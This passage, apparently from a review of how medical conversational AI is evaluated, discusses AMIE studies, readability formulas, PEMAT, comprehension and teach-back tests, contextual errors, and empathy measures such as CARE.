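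The preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes these actors as medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of OSCEs. They may have found an explanation clear because they already knew the medicine, and a patient who has never heard of a statin might rate it quite differently.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to treatment over time. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians worked through 100 cases, each with three visits, again by text chat. Specialists judged AMIE's management no worse than the physicians' and its test and treatment recommendations more precise. The 2025 preprint of the same title gives more detail on communication. Actors and specialists rated several features of each visit, including communication and shared decision-making, on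 five-point scales. For the typical feature, AMIE had the higher rating in 42% of cases and the physician in 8%. The rest were ties or lacked a rating.

Over successive visits, the physicians were more often rated higher than AMIE on communication and shared decision-making, while AMIE's results stayed high. Perhaps the physicians needed time to get to know their patients. A test limited to first visits would not have shown this, which matters for a patient who wants to put off a decision until next year.

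The three-visit design still couldn't show whether good counselling changes what patients do. The gaps of about two days between visits represented weeks or months in the story, and the script specified in advance how the patient responded to treatment. If a physician explained the tablets badly at the first visit, a real patient might not take them, but the actor's next visit would still begin with the symptoms and test results in the script.

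The rating form also included the clinician's role as "patient teacher and salesperson", which could reward persuasion even when the choice is still open. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, one referee worried that nobody had validated the form independently.

Scripts and checklists also limit what an OSCE can measure. In one of Nagda and colleagues' cases, the actor plays Maria Lopez, a 38-year-old office administrator with stomach pain who has been taking ibuprofen every day. The script gives her symptoms, habits and medical history, a fear that it could be cancer, and three questions to ask. This allows a good test of whether the doctor discovers the ibuprofen and responds to her fear. But the checklist gives only two of its 20 points to communication, one for explaining the probable cause clearly and one for reassurance and clear instructions for home care.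 It has no point for asking what she would prefer.

The researchers left out annual check-ups and routine follow-ups for long-term conditions because these offer little chance to test diagnosis. But those are the visits at which a doctor might offer someone a statin. To test how that decision is made, an evaluator would need to write new cases in which the patient has doubts, more than one option is reasonable, and the actor is allowed to decline.

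### Which clinicians, and in which medium

Claims that a system communicates better than doctors depend on which doctors took part. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares language models with trainees and experienced clinicians in a virtual psychiatric setting. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. But the experts scored only 1.22 for expressed empathy, against 2.16 for the best-scoring models, though they scored higher than any model for professional interviewing. The empathy rating covers what clinicians put into words, so efficient, goal-directed interviewers may lose marks for being brief.

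A test's rules can also favour one side. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google compared AMIE with one group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience. AMIE and the clinicians all had to gather information and leave medical advice to a supervising physician. AMIE did better than both groups, but the researchers had set it up for this division of labour, whereas the clinicians had to hold back advice they would normally give. The arrangement may be safer for patients, but it removes most of the counselling that an evaluator of shared decision-making would want to see.

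Sometimes the comparison group performs poorly. A physician who refereed the 2026 disease management study read sample conversations and found one doctor's behaviour "highly questionable". In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee thought another doctor's conversation looked normal. Two transcripts can't show how common the problem was, but outperforming a doctor who is making little effort is weak evidence of an AI's ability. Another referee pointed out that the study judged physicians from India and Canada partly on how closely they followed British guidelines.

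The most common objection to the early AMIE studies is that they used text chat. Doctors rarely consult by typing, and a slow typist may ask fewer questions and write shorter explanations. Nagda and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 20 scenarios, in which both AMIE and physicians consulted by text, audio and video. A language model graded the transcripts.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
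| Physicians, history taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, history taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Physicians, communication | 72.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, communication | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Typing seems to have made the physicians much worse at history taking (asking about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses). They trailed AMIE by about 21 points in text but were nearly level in audio. Their communication score hardly changed. With only 20 scenarios, these figures have wide margins of error, and the grader read transcripts, which don't record tone of voice. The pilot therefore probably wouldn't have detected it if speaking made the physicians warmer.

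In the larger main study, ten American primary care physicians consulted by video with 15 professional actors in 100 new scenarios. The actors also consulted AMIE by video and by text. Twenty other physicians then reviewed the recordings. On the case checklists, they gave AMIE's video consultations 85% for communication and 82% for empathy, compared with 68% and 71% for the physicians. On six more general items, which included shared decision-making and active listening, AMIE scored between 76% and 83% and the physicians between 64% and 70%. So typing can't fully explain AMIE's high communication scores, at least when physicians review the consultations.

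The actors were less convinced of AMIE's advantage. They answered 26 questions about each consultation, and AMIE did significantly better statistically on only two, assessing the patient's condition and explaining it. AMIE scored higher than the physicians for empathy (76% to 69%) and for involving the patient in decisions (79% to 76%), and lower for building a partnership (66% to 74%), but chance could explain all three differences.

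In the 2025 study, actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians, who had to type, on 25 of 26 measures. The change of medium probably explains part of the difference, but the physicians, the actors and AMIE itself had also changed. AMIE also seemed to do worse in text. The actors said they would be happy to see it again after 74% of its text chats, compared with 91% of its video consultations.

Even the video study may have underestimated the physicians. Because AMIE had no face, the researchers asked the physicians to keep their cameras off, so the actors never saw a nod or a look of concern. AMIE's synthetic voice was also easy to recognise, so raters' opinions of AI could have affected their scores. In interviews, seven of the actors described AMIE as unhurried and consistently empathetic, but found its silences awkward. They still considered human doctors the gold standard for social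 connection.

The fairest comparison is probably with clinicians who regularly counsel patients, using their normal medium and with enough time to do it properly. If a system is meant to replace a rushed phone call or a leaflet, the evaluator should also compare it with that, since it is what patients would otherwise get.

### Real patients

Real patients bring their own worries, and they have to live with the decision. They can also come to harm, so early deployments relied on close supervision. For example, when the French health insurer Alan deployed the chatbot Mo in 2024, a physician had to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

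Brodeur and colleagues supervised even more closely when they tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, patients described their problem to AMIE by text chat while a physician watched over a video call, ready to step in. AMIE asked questions, listed possible diagnoses and, if the patient wished, suggested next steps to discuss at the appointment. The patient's own doctor received a transcript and a summary. One hundred patients completed the chat, and the researchers analysed the 98 who also had their appointment.

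The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but with only 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking help for their mental health. Three times the supervisor added something during or after the chat, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

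Most patients rated the conversation favourably, but the physicians who reviewed it gave higher ratings on all four qualities that both groups rated, including empathy and how well AMIE addressed the patient's concerns. Patients also gave lower ratings than actors had in earlier AMIE studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE appeared honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no private information at stake, so their high trust scores are weak evidence of whether patients will trust a system.

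Even these patient ratings may be too high. Patients filled in the questionnaire after the supervising physician had followed up the chat by talking to them, answering questions and correcting any errors, so their ratings may partly reflect goodwill toward the physician. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients, and knew that someone was watching. Halfway through, the researchers switched AMIE to a faster underlying model because of delays, so the results combine two versions of the system.

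The most useful result for counselling is that physicians who didn't know which treatment plans were AMIE's rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004), though they found no clear difference in safety or appropriateness. The clinic doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript, but the plan's faults would affect the patient whatever their cause. Physicians rated AMIE's conversations highly, so a pleasant and thorough conversation doesn't guarantee a plan that a patient can manage.

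The patients never saw AMIE's plans, which the researchers kept only for comparison, so nobody could observe whether patients would have followed them. The researchers had also instructed AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the doctor. Over a fifth of patients said they couldn't rate how well AMIE involved them in treatment decisions, or that the question didn't apply. To measure adherence, researchers would have to let a system counsel patients about treatments they could really take, and then follow those patients for months.

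The study also had no control group of similar patients who hadn't used AMIE. In interviews, doctors said that patients arrived better prepared and that this left more time for counselling and shared decisions. They may be right, but this can't be confirmed without a comparison.

A randomised trial in China shows that such a comparison is possible. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a 2026 review, describes the trial, which tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. The analysis included 2,069 participants. Those who used PreA on their own rated the ease of communication during the specialist visit at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who didn't use it, even though their visits were shorter (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4). These ratings cover the conversation with the specialist, not the one with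 the chatbot. Specialists in the control group received a report containing only the patient's age and sex, so some of the benefit may have come from having a medical history to read beforehand.

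## Measuring whether advice is clear and practical

Patients in the PreA trial rated how easy it was to communicate with their specialist. Such ratings record opinions, and people can find a conversation easy but still misunderstand a medicine. An evaluator can measure clarity by analysing the text, asking people what they think of it, or testing what they understood. *Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information*, the protocol for a review of research on patient leaflets, websites and videos, describes three steps a reader takes: reading to the end, forming a coherent understanding, and responding to the content. Readability formulas, which date from the 1930s, address only the first step.

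### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached to follow a text. It depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a system tells the statin patient one of these two things:

- "Take this pill and you will not have a stroke."
- "Forty people like you would have to take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke."

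The first sentence has 10 words and 10 syllables, and the second has 20 words and 25 syllables. Their grades are

0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × (10 ÷ 10) − 15.59 = 0.1

0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × (25 ÷ 20) − 15.59 = 7.0

By this measure, a child starting school could follow the first sentence, but it is false because, in the illustrative figures, 75 in 1,000 people who take the tablet still have a heart attack or stroke. The second sentence is accurate but scores seven grades worse. Shuffling the words of either sentence into nonsense would not change its grade.

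Readability formulas are still useful for catching needlessly difficult text, which language models often produce. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, 2026) cites earlier work in which models explained a respiratory illness at grades 12 to 14, roughly the end of school to the second year of university, even when asked to simplify. Kafle's own system for diabetes texts checks its output against numerical measures. A readability limit in such a check would catch convoluted prose but not the false sentence about strokes.

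### Expert ratings

A rater using the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) agrees or disagrees with 24 statements about a printed text, which gives separate scores for understandability and actionability. The understandability score uses 17 statements to measure whether people of varied backgrounds could follow and explain the main messages. One of these statements is that the text uses common, everyday language. The actionability score uses the other seven to measure whether people could tell what to do, including one that the text breaks any action into manageable steps.

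The scoring instructions come from AHRQ, the American government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Each "agree" earns one point, each "disagree" earns none, and statements that don't apply drop out:

score = points ÷ applicable statements × 100

Suppose a system gives the statin patient a written summary that meets 14 of the 16 applicable statements on understandability (88%) but only 3 of the 6 on actionability (50%). The summary might explain cholesterol very well but end with a vague instruction such as "discuss next steps with your care team".

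AHRQ also tells raters to ignore what they already know about the subject. This keeps ratings consistent, but someone has to check accuracy separately, as with MedConsultBench's counselling formula.

The tool's developers tested it on 47 adults, with 12 leaflets and videos about colonoscopy and asthma inhalers. People answered 76% of comprehension questions correctly after materials with high understandability scores, and 75% after materials with low ones. The difference was larger for actionability, with 76% correct after high-scoring materials and 63% after low-scoring ones. The developers also calculated reading grades with two other formulas. People found materials with lower grades easier (a correlation of −0.72), but grade had almost no relationship with how many questions they got right (−0.14). One asthma video had the second-highest reading grade of the 12 and the best comprehension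 score, 96%. The test covered very few materials, and everyone in it had adequate health literacy, so difficult text may have troubled them less than it would many patients.

Without a detailed checklist, expert opinion can be even less reliable. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to rate three older chatbots' answers to 15 common questions about emergency care. In 79% of ratings, the clinician judged the answer clear. But the clinicians agreed less than chance would predict about which questions had the clearer answers (an intraclass correlation of −0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). This may be partly because most ratings were favourable, which left little difference between answers to agree on. No patients read the answers, so the study measured only clinicians' opinions.

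### When formulas, patients and experts disagree

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) compared existing expert answers to health questions with answers from several language models, since superseded by newer ones. Fifty of the questions came from American government health websites, and 50 were ones patients had asked doctors online. The researchers calculated reading grades and asked patients and medical professionals to rate answers from 1 to 5.

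On the website questions, the experts' answers averaged a reading grade level of 11.5 and GPT-5's averaged 16.9, so the experts' answers were much easier to read according to the formula. But patients found GPT-5's answers easier to understand, rating them 3.2 compared with 2.1 for the experts' answers.

The researchers had instructed the models to answer in a formal, scientific tone, which probably explains much of GPT-5's high reading grade. A second prompt, which they call the empathy prompt, lowered the grade to 10.0. In it, they asked for short sentences, common words and a lower Flesch-Kincaid score, but didn't mention feelings. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-5 could follow an instruction to write simply, not that empathy makes medical advice easier to read.

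Simpler answers may also have been less accurate. On the questions from patients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.75 for ease of understanding with the formal instructions and 4.85 with the simpler ones, but the medical professionals' ratings of its accuracy fell from 5.0 to 1.5. The published spreads are consistent with only two expert ratings per figure, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. Patients trusted the simpler answers slightly more, so if the experts were right, patients didn't notice the loss of accuracy. The researchers also used software to measure how similar each answer was in meaning to the doctor's. For Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, similarity stayed at 0.80 while the accuracy rating dropped from 2.5 to 1.5. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that such software can miss a wrong dose.

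Nobody in the study took a comprehension test, so it can't show which answers patients understood best.

### Comprehension questions

A comprehension test consists of questions that have right answers. The statin patient might have to say how many people in 1,000 avoid a heart attack or stroke by taking the tablet, or what to do if their muscles ache. Some people will already know the answers, so an evaluator should ask the same questions before the conversation too. The evaluator should also allow for guessing, since someone who knows nothing can expect to get a third of the questions right if each has three options.

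In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model. The 31 texts included medical research articles and writing on law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions, and the benefit held whether or not they could look back at the text. This is good evidence that simplification can improve comprehension, though the gain was small and the readers weren't making decisions about their own treatment.

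Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, used comprehension to train a system. Their NoteAid-Chatbot explains discharge notes, the records that hospitals write when patients go home. It is a small language model that first learned from made-up conversations between an educator and a patient. It then practised on a simulated patient, played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, which took a quiz of five to ten multiple-choice questions after each conversation. The chatbot's reward was the share of questions the simulated patient got right:

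reward = correct answers ÷ questions

As training adjusted the chatbot towards replies that earned more reward, its replies became shorter and their average reading grade fell from 7.6 to 7.2, although the reward did not include reading grade. The researchers cite grades six to eight as suitable for patients. Most of the improvement came earlier, when the model learned from the made-up conversations. Before that, it wrote at grade 10.8.

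The reward measured how well a program answered questions, so the researchers also ran a small test with people. Thirteen students played patients. Each chatted for 15 minutes with an educator who had a real discharge note that the student couldn't see, then took a quiz on the note.

| Educator | Students taught | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 0.719 |
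| Expert | 4 | 0.750 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot teaches better than non-experts, but their test is far too small to establish that. The difference of 0.069 is less than one question per student on a ten-question quiz, and the groups were too small for a significance test. The students didn't take the quiz before the chat, so their scores don't measure how much they learned from it. They also had good health literacy and were learning about someone else's hospital stay, so it remains unknown whether the chatbot helps real patients understand more.

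### Teach-back

In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the plan in their own words, corrects any misunderstanding, and asks again. A tactful clinician presents this as a check on their own explanation, for example by saying, "I've covered a lot, and I want to check that I made sense. How would you describe this to a friend?" Teach-back is more demanding than a multiple-choice quiz because the patient has to recall the plan instead of recognising it in a list of options. It also reveals much more than asking "OK?" at the end, because most people say yes to that.

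A rubric can award a mark when the system asks for teach-back, but that is only a process score. A system could ask the question, receive a muddled answer and reply "Great!" It is more informative to score what the patient says against a short list. For the statin patient, the list might be:

- about 25 in 1,000 people like them avoid a heart attack or stroke by taking the tablet for ten years
- going without the tablet is a reasonable option
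- whom to contact if their muscles ache
- what they have decided to do next, even if that is to wait.

Suppose the patient says, "It's good for my heart, and I ring the surgery if my legs hurt." That covers one of the four points. A good system would go back to the size of the benefit and the alternative before moving on.

Simulated patients are poor subjects for teach-back because the language model playing the patient has the whole conversation in its input and can usually repeat it accurately, which most people can't do. Explaining something aloud helps people remember it, so to compare two systems fairly, an evaluator should ask everyone the same teach-back questions after the conversation ends, and preferably again a few weeks later, when patients have to act on what they remember.

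### Clear statements that mislead

A patient can repeat an explanation perfectly and still have the wrong impression, if the explanation itself gave it. "This pill cuts your risk by a quarter" describes the relative reduction in risk. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two risks:

relative reduction = (10% − 7.5%) ÷ 10% = 25%

absolute reduction = 10% − 7.5% = 2.5 percentage points, or 25 in 1,000 people

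The relative figure is the same for people who stand to gain very different amounts:

| Ten-year risk without the tablet | Ten-year risk with it | Relative reduction | People in 1,000 who avoid an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | A quarter | 100 |
| 10% | 7.5% | A quarter | 25 |
| 1% | 0.75% | A quarter | 2.5 |

The sentence about a quarter could score well on every clarity measure. It has eight words and nine syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.8. A PEMAT rater would find everyday language and no calculations for the reader to do. A patient quizzed on how much the tablet lowers the risk can correctly answer "by a quarter", and can repeat that in teach-back. But they might still believe that 250 people in 1,000 benefit, which is ten times the real number.

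An evaluator can detect this by asking how many people in 1,000 would have a heart attack or stroke with and without the tablet. The rubric should also require the system to describe benefits and harms in the same way. Giving the benefit as "a quarter" and muscle problems as a few people in 1,000 slants the comparison towards the tablet. Saying "For 975 people in 1,000, it makes no difference to whether they have a heart attack or stroke" is accurate on the illustrative figures, but on its own it could put off someone who would have valued the benefit. Giving both counts, 100 without the tablet and 75 with it, leaves less room for either slant.

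### Advice that this patient can follow

The PEMAT's actionability scale measures whether a text gives a clear next step. "Take one tablet every evening, collect a new pack each month, and have a blood test in three months" should score well. But this advice is general, and the scale doesn't measure whether a particular patient can manage it. To give advice that the patient can manage, the system has to find out about their life and adapt the plan to it.

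| What the patient reveals | How the plan could change |
|---|---|
| Money: they pay for each prescription | A cheap generic version, in larger packs |
| Time: they work night shifts | A statin they can take at any hour, and a blood test at a time they can attend |
| Side effects: they fear muscle pain | A named contact, and an agreement to review the dose or drug if pain starts |
| Other treatments: they already take several medicines | A check for interactions, and one time of day for as many tablets as possible |

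Treatment burden is the work that treatment creates for a patient and its effect on their life. It includes taking tablets, collecting prescriptions, travelling to appointments, paying bills and watching for side effects. Taking a statin daily for ten years means about 3,650 tablets. For each person who avoids a heart attack or stroke, 40 people are treated, and together they take about 146,000 tablets. Many people would hardly notice one tablet a day, but the statin patient would. Burden also accumulates across illnesses, so an easy plan may be too much for someone who already follows three others. An evaluator can't judge the burden from the advice alone. One approach is to have the system list everything the patient would need to do in an ordinary week, including existing treatments, and then ask the patient how hard that would be.

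Patients may prefer a treatment they can't manage. *On paper it was a surgical success*, a 2026 interview study about specialist care, argues that shared decision-making often brings out patients' preferences but misses their social and economic circumstances. The statin patient might choose the tablet and then find that they can't afford it.

### Contextual errors

The American researchers Saul Weiner and Alan Schwartz study what happens when clinicians overlook such circumstances. They call it a contextual error when this leads to an inappropriate plan. For example, a doctor might increase a patient's diabetes medicine because their blood sugar has risen, when the real problem is that the patient's memory is failing and they miss doses. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, list ten areas for a clinician to consider:

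- access to care, money, social support and competing responsibilities
- skills and abilities, emotional state and the relationship with clinicians
- cultural beliefs, spiritual beliefs and attitude towards illness.

In an earlier experiment, patient actors made nearly 400 unannounced visits to more than 100 physicians. The physicians provided appropriate care in 73% of visits when following the research evidence was enough, but in only 22% when they also had to consider the patient's circumstances. According to the Schwartz Center's *Listening for What Matters* (2019), contextual errors led to unnecessary tests and treatments that cost an average of $231 a visit.

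The 2013 study looked at real patients. At two clinics for American military veterans, patients carried hidden recorders into appointments with 139 trainee doctors, who had agreed to this in advance. The researchers then scored each visit in four steps:

1. One coder searched the medical record for warning signs, such as missed appointments or uncollected prescriptions.
2. Two others wrote down a question the doctor should ask about the sign, and listened for something close to it.
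3. They noted any underlying circumstance that came up, whether or not the doctor had asked.
4. They wrote down a suitable response and checked whether the doctor's plan came close to it.

A coder who didn't know these results then followed the patient's record for up to nine months to see whether the original problem had improved.

Doctors asked about 177 of the 548 warning signs (32%). The recordings revealed 208 relevant circumstances, and the doctors' plans addressed 123 of them (59%). Outcomes were available for 157 of the 208 circumstances.

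| Did the plan address the circumstance? | Cases with outcomes | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 96 | 68 (71%) |
| No | 61 | 28 (46%) |

Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.002). But the researchers couldn't randomise whether doctors responded to a circumstance, and doctors may have dealt with the problems that were easiest to fix. Any improvement counted, even a very small fall in blood pressure. Patients at these clinics were 98% men and had an average age of 62, so the results may differ elsewhere.

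One part of the scoring also conflicts with informed refusal. If a patient had declined recommended preventive care, such as a vaccine or a colonoscopy, the study counted later getting that care as a good outcome and not getting it as a poor one. An evaluator who borrows the method should change that rule.

A larger programme gave clinicians feedback based on patients' recordings. In *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) again found better outcomes when plans took account of patients' circumstances, with odds of improvement about 2.5 times as high. *Finding the Value*, a study of recorded clinic visits, reports that across 4,496 visits in that programme, clinicians addressed such circumstances 67% of the time, rising to 72% with feedback. The increase was modest, but avoided hospital stays saved an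 estimated $25.2 million.

The four steps would also work for conversations with an AI system. In MedConsultBench's constraint test, the patient volunteers the problem, so a system can pass without asking about it. A contextual test would give only a hint. The statin patient might mention that they haven't collected their blood pressure tablets lately, but say that they can't afford them only if the system asks why. The evaluator would record whether the system asked and whether its plan dealt with the cost. Some hints should appear only in the medical record. Reviewers judged the clinic doctors' plans more practical than AMIE's, but only the doctors had access to the record. Other cases should include hints that don't point to a real problem, because more than half of the warning signs in the veterans' study revealed no relevant circumstance. A system that treats every late prescription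 as a sign of hardship would waste the patient's time and might offend them.

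## Measuring empathy

A patient who has stopped collecting their tablets may tell a sympathetic listener why, but say nothing to one who sounds annoyed. Evaluators usually call the listener's sympathy "empathy", but use the word for four different things. Suppose the statin patient says, "My uncle took those and could hardly climb the stairs."

| Part of empathy | What it could mean here | Who can judge it |
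|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emotion | The system works out that the patient is afraid of muscle pain | Someone who knows what the patient feels |
| Expressing understanding | It replies that seeing this happen to a relative would make many people wary | Anyone who reads the transcript |
| The patient feeling understood | The patient thinks, "Yes, that's what bothers me" | Only the patient |
| Acting on it | It explains how likely muscle pain is, what they could do about it, and that they could decline the tablet | Anyone who knows the patient's worries and reads the advice |

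A system can do well on one measure of empathy and badly on another. AMIE, for example, often failed to detect a patient's mood, yet physicians rated its consultations highly for empathy.

### What each instrument measures

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure is a questionnaire that patients fill in about a one-to-one consultation. According to the CARE Measure website, researchers at Glasgow and Edinburgh universities developed it, originally for family doctors. UC San Diego reproduces its ten questions. Seven cover how the doctor treated the patient, such as whether the doctor really listened and fully understood the patient's concerns. The other three cover how well the doctor explained things, helped the patient take control, and made a plan with them. CARE therefore mainly measures whether patients felt understood, but also whether the doctor acted on that understanding.

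Patients answer each question from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so the total runs from 10 to 50. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2024) allows up to two missing or "not applicable" answers and replaces them with the average of the others. In effect,

CARE score = 10 × average of the answered questions

Suppose the statin patient gives one system 5 on each of the seven questions about how it treated them, but only 2 on each of the other three, for a total of 35 + 6 = 41. Another system gets 4 on every question, for a total of 40. The system that listened very well but explained and planned badly has the slightly higher total, so an evaluator should also look at the separate answers.

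CARE may also be unable to distinguish between two good systems, because high scores are common. About a quarter of patients gave the maximum score when the questionnaire was being developed, according to *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*.

The Jefferson scales come in two versions. Doctors assess their own empathy by rating their agreement with 20 statements about themselves, while patients rate five statements about their doctor, which focus more on understanding than on warmth. Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, gave the scales to 51 doctors in Brazil and 945 of their patients. The doctors' total scores had almost no correlation with their patients' CARE scores (0.01), and only a weak, statistically non-significant one with the patients' Jefferson scores (0.23). A later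 Brazilian study of 86 doctors in training, *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, also found no correlation between the total scores. If doctors' self-ratings are such a poor guide to their patients' experience, there seems little point in asking a language model to rate its own empathy.

The two patient questionnaires aren't interchangeable either. Their correlation was 0.56, so they share about a third of their variation. Patients at the private clinic also gave higher CARE scores than those at the public one (43.5 compared with 38.2). The doctors may have behaved differently, but waiting times or surroundings could have affected the ratings too. Differences in setting could also skew a comparison between a system used at home and doctors in a crowded hospital.

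Examination rubrics mostly measure expressed empathy, because an examiner or LLM judge scores what is visible in the conversation. MedConsultBench's empathy score, for example, measures whether a reply acknowledges the patient's feelings or concerns. Patient actors can also report whether they felt heard, although they don't have to decide whether to take a prescribed medicine. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* (2026) describes how researchers in Barcelona adapted CARE so that actors could rate medical students.

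The simplest way to measure empathy is to ask an observer a single question, such as "How empathetic is this reply, from 1 to 5?" This is quick and inexpensive, and most comparisons between AI and clinicians have relied on it.

### How AI came to outscore doctors

The best-known comparison is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers, and put each one to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier. They then showed ChatGPT's reply and the doctor's to three clinicians without identifying the writers. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

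The people who asked the questions in the study did not rate the replies. The clinicians who judged the replies were also co-authors, and their rating scale combined "empathy or bedside manner" in one untested question. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, so their replies may be a poor guide to how they treat their own patients.

Many similar studies followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 from 2023 and 2024, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. They pooled 13 studies, all of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Because the studies used different rating scales, the reviewers converted each result to a standardised difference:

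standardised difference = (average AI rating − average clinician rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The pooled value was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated above a randomly chosen clinician's about 73% of the time.

This average combines very different results. The individual studies ranged from −0.99, where dermatologists did much better than ChatGPT, to 2.08, where ChatGPT did much better than staff answering patients' complaints. Chance explains almost none of this spread (I² = 97%), so the pooled figure can't predict the result in any particular clinic. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies. The results of those two were 0.48 and −0.99, both below the average. Doctors may write with more empathy to people they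 know, but two studies are too few to establish this.

Raters in all 15 studies judged written text, in one case transcripts of spoken conversations. None of the raters had asked the questions being answered, even in the studies that used patients as raters. In one of those, described in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), 64 patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 for empathy and physicians 2.70. These studies are good evidence that ChatGPT's written replies expressed more empathy than the clinicians' did, but they don't show that patients felt better understood.

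Fourteen of the 15 also used unvalidated rating methods, although Howick (2025), one of the reviewers, told general readers in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters had used validated tools. The one study that used a validated scale, CARE, found a difference of only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Its standardised difference of 0.15 was the smallest among the pooled studies that favoured AI. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on single questions.

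### Longer replies

Length could explain part of ChatGPT's lead. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, its replies averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors' replies. A longer reply has more room for a sympathetic sentence, and readers may also think the writer put more effort into it.

The researchers checked whether length explained the preference by looking only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies. The clinicians rating the replies still preferred ChatGPT's, but in 62% of evaluations instead of 79%. This doesn't rule out length as an explanation, because the doctors' longest quarter included replies of only about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. One study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues tested length more directly, using questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers scored higher for empathy than the clinicians'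 answers, but its brief answers did not score significantly differently.

Longer replies deserve some of the credit they get for empathy, since a patient who gets two lines about a frightening symptom may reasonably feel brushed off. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had research assistants look for 13 features in 65 pairs of replies from the Reddit study. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation of feelings, reassurance and praise for seeking help, but the largest difference was that the doctors' replies seemed hurried.

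An evaluator can first compare replies of similar length, then compare replies of whatever length each side normally writes. The first comparison shows whether the wording differs in empathy, and the second also includes the effect of length. Without the first, a developer could raise a system's empathy score just by making its replies longer.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

In *DiaGuide-LLM*, Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to 113 questions about diabetes with answers from health professionals. The questions came mainly from Norwegian and Danish patient organisations. The answers were nearly equal in length, averaging 122 words for GPT-4o and 115 for the professionals. In 1,810 evaluations, 273 people scored the answers from 1 to 5 for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy. Most of these raters had diabetes, worked in health care, or both.

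In the headline result, GPT-4o scored higher in 46.7% of evaluations and professionals in 23.3%, with ties in the rest. But these can't be shares of the 1,810 evaluations, because participants rated answers one at a time rather than in pairs. The published margin of error for the 46.7% ranges from 28.8% to 64.5%, which would fit 14 wins in 30 comparisons. The ratings themselves differ slightly, with 39% of GPT-4o's empathy ratings at 3 or lower, compared with 48% of the professionals'. The researchers had also told GPT-4o, but not the professionals, to use compassionate language.

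Ratings of knowledge, helpfulness and empathy tended to rise and fall together. The correlation between knowledge and helpfulness was above 0.80, which suggests that people barely distinguished between them, while the correlation between empathy and helpfulness was moderate. One possible reason the ratings moved together is the halo effect, in which a person's opinion of one quality influences their ratings of others. For example, people may give a medically detailed answer a 4 for empathy without looking for any sign of empathy, or assume that a kind answer is also accurate.

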